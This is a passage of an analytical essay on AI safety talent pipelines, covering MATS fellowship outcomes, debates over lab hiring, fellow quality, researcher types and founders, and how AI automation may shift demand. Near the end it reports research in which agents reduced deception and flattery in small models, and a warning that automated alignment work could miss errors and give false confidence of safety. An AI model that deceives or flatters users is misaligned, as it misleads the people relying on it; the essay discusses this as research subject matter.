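Kidd replied that the main goal of MATS was to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, not to be the only reason they got there. He presumed that the best applicants would take a better option, such as a full-time job at a safety organisation, if they had one. If so, those who joined MATS had no better offer at the time, but some might have received one a few months later. Speed is a legitimate goal if AGI is only a few years away, because a few months would still matter, but starting someone's safety career a few months earlier is a smaller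 benefit than adding a whole career.

Kidd added that Coefficient Giving had made several detailed studies of MATS's impact and never released them. MATS has since adopted a stricter standard than his reply suggests. In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, MATS described its understanding of its impact as "still more qualitative than it should be". It wanted someone to measure the difference each additional fellow and mentor made, instead of just counting outcomes.

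### Were the labs absorbing the fellows?

A job that someone got because of a program may still do no good. One alumnus told MATS that they probably would not have gone into technical research without the program, and that they were less than 70% sure the change was for the better.

Habryka had much stronger doubts about jobs at the frontier labs. In November 2025, in the discussion of *AI safety undervalues founders*, he argued that growing the field mostly meant "shoveling talent into" those labs. He thought that having so many safety researchers there had put pressure on people to play down the danger, and he did not think their work had made the models much safer. He considered the Chinese model Kimi K2 about as well aligned as anything Anthropic was making. His argument implies that some of the 80% whom MATS counts as successes are contributing to the problem.

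Kidd saw some value in Anthropic's safety work, and he wanted more people there preparing for more dangerous models. He hoped safety research would lower the "alignment tax", the extra cost of building an AI system safely, so that companies would be more willing to pay it. He also wanted nonprofits to do more auditing and research, and advocacy groups to do more to change public opinion.

They disagreed about whether safety staff change what a lab builds or mainly make the lab look responsible, and a count of alumni can't settle that. A breakdown by lab and role would at least show how many alumni the disagreement concerns. One of Clay's readers asked for this breakdown, and Clay offered to look into it, but his 4.5% figure excludes everyone on a safety team. MATS's recruitment post listed Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside nonprofits and the UK's AI Security Institute, and gave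 only a combined total of more than 200 people.

### Were the fellows getting worse?

Habryka connected the labs to his other complaint, that the quality of the median fellow had declined. He argued that companies hiring machine learning researchers have the most money and offer some of the most prestigious jobs in the world, so a program that leads to those jobs will attract people who want them. Kidd thought Habryka was noticing a shift from theoretical research to experiments. Fellows now spent more time running experiments and less reading about strategy, which Kidd considered an improvement. He acknowledged that a smaller share of each cohort seemed suited to coming up with new research ideas, but thought the number of such fellows had grown because the cohorts were larger.

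He also cited the fall in MATS's acceptance rate from 33% to 4.3%. The lower figure, for the summer of 2025, counts everyone who began an application. Kidd put the rate at about 7% among people who completed every stage. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports 1,454 completed applications for that summer, which is consistent with his estimate for a cohort of 98 fellows. The rate for the summer of 2026 was roughly 5%.

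A low acceptance rate shows that many people applied, but not that those accepted were better. Habryka objected to using it as evidence, and Kidd agreed that it was not enough by itself. Habryka found mentors' ratings more interesting, but suspected they had risen only because more mentors now wanted machine learning skill and little else. He wondered whether MATS could show how each mentor's ratings had changed.

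Data from 2026 do not fully support either Kidd or Habryka. MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports average ratings out of ten of 7.20 for the summer 2024 cohort, 7.34 for the next, 7.16 for summer 2025 and 7.52 for winter 2026. The first three ratings, the latest available when the two men argued, show neither the steady rise Kidd described nor a steady fall. But the data start too late to test Habryka's comparison with the earliest cohorts, and they do not follow individual mentors.

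The ratings are a weak test of his complaint, because mentors who rated a fellow highly on one measure usually did so on all four: knowledge of AI safety, commitment to the mission, technical skill and research ability. MATS found that a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 70% of the variation, so the separate scores are weak evidence of whether fellows understood the risk.

Kidd had also cited rising scores on CodeSignal, a commercial coding test. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compared the scores with applicants' outcomes in three cohorts. In a random pairing of a successful and an unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the better score 70 to 78% of the time. Among those who became fellows, however, the scores had almost no relationship with mentors' ratings. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match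 and 0 no relationship.

In all three cohorts, fellows with higher coding scores tended to get slightly lower marks for commitment to the mission, with correlations of −0.29, −0.33 and −0.14. This pattern fits Habryka's view, but it could also result from how MATS chose fellows. Someone with a poor coding score probably needed another strength to get in, such as unusual commitment, so the two would tend to be negatively correlated among fellows even if they were unrelated among applicants. The samples were also small, at 57 to 71 fellows per cohort. The results do undermine Kidd's use of the test as a sign of quality, and MATS's analysts recommended that the program drop it or give it less weight when choosing fellows for autumn 2026.

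## Did the field need more researchers, engineers, managers or founders?

The shift towards experiments, which Habryka disliked, was partly deliberate. In 2024 MATS decided to favor applicants who were good at running experiments, because most employers wanted to hire them. It based the decision on interviews with 31 senior researchers, heads of organisations, funders and policy experts in the winter and spring of that year. *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams* (2024), by yams (a forum username), Jones, Kidd and colleagues, describes the results.

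### Connectors, Iterators and Amplifiers

The authors sorted people into three loose types. A Connector has original ideas that link theory to experiments, and uses a theoretical picture of the problem to decide which experiments matter. The alignment theorist Paul Christiano was one example. An Iterator runs experiments quickly and uses each result to decide what to try next. The main example was Ethan Perez, whose skill at setting priorities had let him contribute to a wide range of projects. An Amplifier knows enough to do research but achieves more as a manager or communicator who makes other people productive. The authors named no individual Amplifier, but said Amplifiers staffed most organisations that train and recruit for the field, including MATS.

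| Employer | First choice | Second choice |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams at frontier labs | Iterators | Amplifiers |
| Technical organisations with fewer than 10 staff | Iterators | Machine learning engineers |
| Technical organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Amplifiers | Iterators |
| Independent research | Iterators | Connectors |

The labs had a backlog of experiments and wanted experienced Iterators who could also cope with a huge codebase. Most small organisations had formed around one Connector's idea, so they needed people to carry it out. As organisations approached 20 staff, they began to want Amplifiers to manage people and projects. The preference attributed to funders is partly a guess. Funders told MATS that they had plenty of talented applicants but wanted more proposals in a few established research directions, and MATS inferred that they would prefer Iterators.

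The project began as a check on the claim that AI safety mainly lacked research leadership, which was close to what Kidd had argued in 2023. The interviews only partly supported this claim, which applied mostly to mid-sized organisations, and even they often needed someone good with people more than someone with original ideas. Several growing organisations said candidates with a strong research vision tended to be bad at compromise. Their leaders already supplied the vision, so they preferred a cooperative manager.

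Iterators also suited MATS. Their papers or code usually made them easy to identify, and they could do useful work early. Interviewees thought recognising a good Connector took weeks of conversation with several experts, which is a large part of a ten-week program. Many inexperienced would-be Connectors were applying to MATS, but few employers wanted them. MATS therefore had a reason to welcome the ranking, though that doesn't make it wrong. MATS did not report how many interviewees held each view.

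### How many managers, and how many Connectors?

A member of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of AI models, objected that the study underrated managers and research engineers. The team considered a manager its most important hire because a lack of managers was likely to limit its growth. The team member also said that one of the team's recent papers would have been impossible without research engineers.

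One of the authors replied that this did not conflict with the study. Each new manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators, so a lab can need a manager most urgently while the field needs to train several times as many Iterators as managers. On this estimate, ten new teams would need 10 to 20 Amplifiers and 50 to 100 Iterators. The author credited a manager with about half of a team's output, or the work of 2.5 to 5 employees, if the lab could not have hired the team otherwise. The author also considered research engineers a kind of Iterator.

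The arithmetic gives the number of people of each type to train, and it also shows how much a shortage of managers would limit hiring. If a program trains 100 Iterators and employers can find only five new managers, 25 to 50 of the Iterators can get jobs, and training another 100 would not help. Labs can ease the shortage by promoting their own staff or, as Anthropic seems to have done, by assigning more people to each manager.

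Another commenter doubted that a research direction with 100 people would gain much from more Iterators. The author answered that many interviewees had asked for about 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them and one or two Connectors. The author also thought that five Iterators with one Amplifier and one Connector would achieve more in interpretability than 30 Iterators.

The weakest part of the study is what it implies about Connectors. One reader said that asking existing organisations how many Connectors they need is like asking a company how many CEOs it wants. A company that has a CEO does not want a second one, but there may still be too few people who can start companies. MATS could interview only organisations that already existed. The author said that the team had deliberately avoided commenting much on what new organisations would need, and Kidd told another critic that the report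 described the jobs and funding that existed, not those that ought to exist. So the interviews are good evidence about who could get hired in 2024, but not about whether the field had enough original thinkers.

### Did the programs select too heavily for research?

In 2025 Clay, who had compiled the profiles of former fellows, argued that the programs trained too many researchers and too few people for other work. He counted more than 20 full-time fellowships in AI safety. Only three were for non-researchers, and each of those accepted at most 2% of applicants. Clay himself had completed a selective pre-university fellowship and then spent six months applying to others without success.

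He thought research fellowships had become a filter for the whole field. A program that takes the top 5% of researchers will reject someone at the 94th percentile, even if that person would be at the 99th percentile in government or advocacy work. Newcomers see mostly research programs and conclude that research is the only way in. People who get a fellowship can later cite it as proof of commitment when they apply for other jobs, so many of those jobs go to people whose main skill is research.

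To show what the field needed, Clay cited a survey of 25 leaders in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and has supplied many of AI safety's members. The leaders most wanted to recruit people with skills in leadership, policy and media engagement. Clay classed all seven of the most valued skills as management or communication. One reader objected that leadership, strategy and knowledge of government are neither management nor communication. The reader thought people were already putting a lot of effort into training for policy work, and that there was no leadership program mostly because nobody knew how to run a good one.

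*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* discusses what appears to be the same survey, from the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, and notes that the answers were about effective altruism as a whole. It is unclear how far they apply to AI safety.

Clay asked readers to imagine two candidates for a senior management job. One went through MATS, became a researcher and then managed other researchers. The other took a business degree, managed people at a technology company and discovered AI safety in mid-career. Clay expected employers to prefer the MATS alumnus because they would look more committed. A commenter who had done a lot of hiring would also choose the MATS alumnus, but for their technical understanding. The commenter had trained technical people to be adequate managers, but could not teach a career manager enough about the technical work to prioritise projects. A former civil servant agreed,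 and recalled teaching mathematics to non-technical staff at an effective altruist organisation until all of them dropped out.

The experienced hirer said that commitment was hardly a factor, and had hired at least four people who looked less committed than either of Clay's candidates. But they also admitted that employers know what success at MATS looks like, and that a reviewer who missed what was special about those four might have passed over two or three of them. This supports part of Clay's case, since people from unfamiliar backgrounds are easier to overlook.

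The hirer's argument is convincing for managers who set research priorities, but less so for people who handle budgets, run events or speak to politicians. The 2024 interviewees said that organisations often did well with Amplifiers who had little previous contact with AI safety. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, organisations could usually hire finance and legal staff from outside, but program managers needed to know the field. Many general roles attracted hundreds of applicants, but almost none met the employer's standards. For senior operations jobs, employers mostly had to choose between committed juniors and experienced people with little interest in the mission. These findings rest partly on five interviews, anecdotes and unpublished data, but they fit Clay's view that the usual route into the field prepared few people for such work.

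More fellowships for non-researchers would not necessarily solve this. A commenter on Clay's argument pointed out that a weak junior researcher mostly wastes a mentor's time, whereas bad operations work can harm the whole organisation. Employers may therefore be even less willing to let beginners learn operations work on the job.

### Were founders undervalued?

Hobbhahn had called for new organisations in 2023 because good applicants had nowhere to work. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, published in November 2025, Kidd argued that the field was steering people who could start such organisations into research. Researchers often had higher status, better pay and easier access to offices and advisers than founders. Even the successful founders he listed, including Hobbhahn, mostly did a lot of research themselves. Kidd also thought that the cautious, theoretical temperament that leads people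 to worry about AI differs from the one that helps people win over investors and launch companies. He wanted podcasts and career advisers to feature founders more, and funders to invite proposals for new organisations. He acknowledged that being a founder gave him a conflict of interest, and said he had less evidence than he would have liked.

Kidd used his own case to answer the possible objection that great founders succeed without help. He had attended a workshop that Lightcone ran in the winter of 2021–22, and thought that without it he would have struggled to make the connections that helped MATS grow.

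Habryka agreed that many more people should start organisations, but thought Kidd's reasons were weak. He argued that anyone who only wanted the field to be bigger could join a large organisation and help it recruit. He also thought founders in AI safety need better strategic judgement than founders elsewhere. An ordinary start-up loses customers if it makes the wrong thing, but a safety organisation can grow for years while doing useless or harmful work, so its founder has to notice the mistake. Habryka thought the best founders had developed their own understanding of the problem, often by writing a great deal. He expected young founders who lacked this understanding to end up selling labs simulated tasks for training models. He made a similar criticism of MATS, saying almost none of its staff did the kind of research it was trying to teach, which made it harder for them to steer the program.

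Kidd replied that founders should test their ideas thoroughly, but did not all need to publish original research. He knew of only two start-ups from the AI safety community that sold the kind of training material Habryka described, compared with about 150 organisations that promoted safety. Habryka answered that this business had only recently become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more would appear within a year or two. Counting organisations is also a poor way to measure harm, because one successful supplier to the labs could outweigh many small nonprofits. But Habryka's test is hard to apply because, as another reader pointed out, it is not clear how anyone recognises or learns good strategic judgement.

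Another critic thought that founders in AI safety should be cautious. An investor in an ordinary start-up can lose only the money invested, so it makes sense to back many risky ventures and hope that one succeeds. A safety organisation, however, can do far more harm than its budget would suggest. Kidd thought that few safety organisations could do enough harm to outweigh their expected benefits, with exceptions such as a new frontier AI company.

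*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* found no solid evidence that founders were scarce, and no incubator (an organisation that helps founders get started) that had reported a shortage of promising candidates. The review's guess was that the field could use more founders, though it might instead have enough of them and too little support. It added that incubators and funders look for credibility, which people usually gain through the research programs. If so, Kidd's complaint and Clay's have the same cause, because someone who would make a good founder but a mediocre researcher has trouble getting incubators and funders to consider them.

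### Would AI change which people the field needed?

By the end of 2025, employers expected the 2024 ranking to change. Most of the technical organisations that Teichman interviewed for MATS thought Connectors would become more valuable within two years, as AI took over the daily work of running experiments. Labs still wanted Iterators but said AI would largely replace their skills within a few years. They were starting to look for Iterators with exceptional "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance. Demand for Amplifiers was also growing, especially in governance. These forecasts deserve some caution. The people MATS interviewed in 2024 had disagreed about future needs, and Teichman told a reader who asked that MATS had not formally checked how well the earlier report had held up.

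Less than a year later, AI agents were already doing well at some of the work that employers expected to automate. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten faults in small AI models, including deception and flattery of the user. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and sharing their results. A separate program scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score.

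For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the faults. The best AI method beat the best human method on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic reported that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the researchers closed 20%. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for the full 48 hours cost about $960. Eight hours of one researcher's time cost $1,200, at $150 an hour.

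Chen and colleagues pointed out that the contest was uneven. The researchers could not test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The result is therefore stronger evidence about the value of fast iteration than about who has better ideas. That is bad news for junior Iterators, because employers had wanted them for quick iteration.

Another part of the experiment raises doubts about the value of human judgement too. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two groups did about equally well. But people had already chosen which faults to fix and how to measure them, and the agents had read earlier human research. Many safety problems have no such measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that AI research on such problems could contain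 serious errors that neither people nor other AI agents notice, giving false confidence that a model is safe.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested judgement more directly. They asked AI models which of two proposals for safety research was better, and compared the answers with those of experienced researchers on 92 pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another human researcher would agree an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score could be off by about ten percentage points, so even the best model may have done little better than chance.

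The human figure overstates how often the researchers agreed, though. Before they discussed the proposals, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues reached 77% by having them talk through their disagreements, then keeping only the judgements they felt strongly about and the pairs with clearly different scores. A reader of *TASTE* also thought that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. If experienced researchers disagree this much about which proposals are good, employers who want to hire for taste will have trouble recognising it, and fellowships will have trouble showing that they teach it.

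AI also seems to be better at some kinds of judgement than others. In November, *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared AI research proposals with papers people published that year. Expert reviewers who did not know which were which rated the AI proposals lower, most of all on chance of success. The models could find the topics researchers were working on but rarely came up with the same specific approaches. On this evidence, the employers were right to expect that running routine experiments would lose value sooner than deciding what to try.

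Automation also affects how people acquire taste. In 2024, yams and colleagues wrote that Iterators develop it by running many experiments while following the field's debates. If employers give those experiments to AI, juniors will lose the work that used to prepare them for senior roles. But a junior who directs a team of agents at $4 an hour each can see the results of far more experiments than one who runs them by hand.
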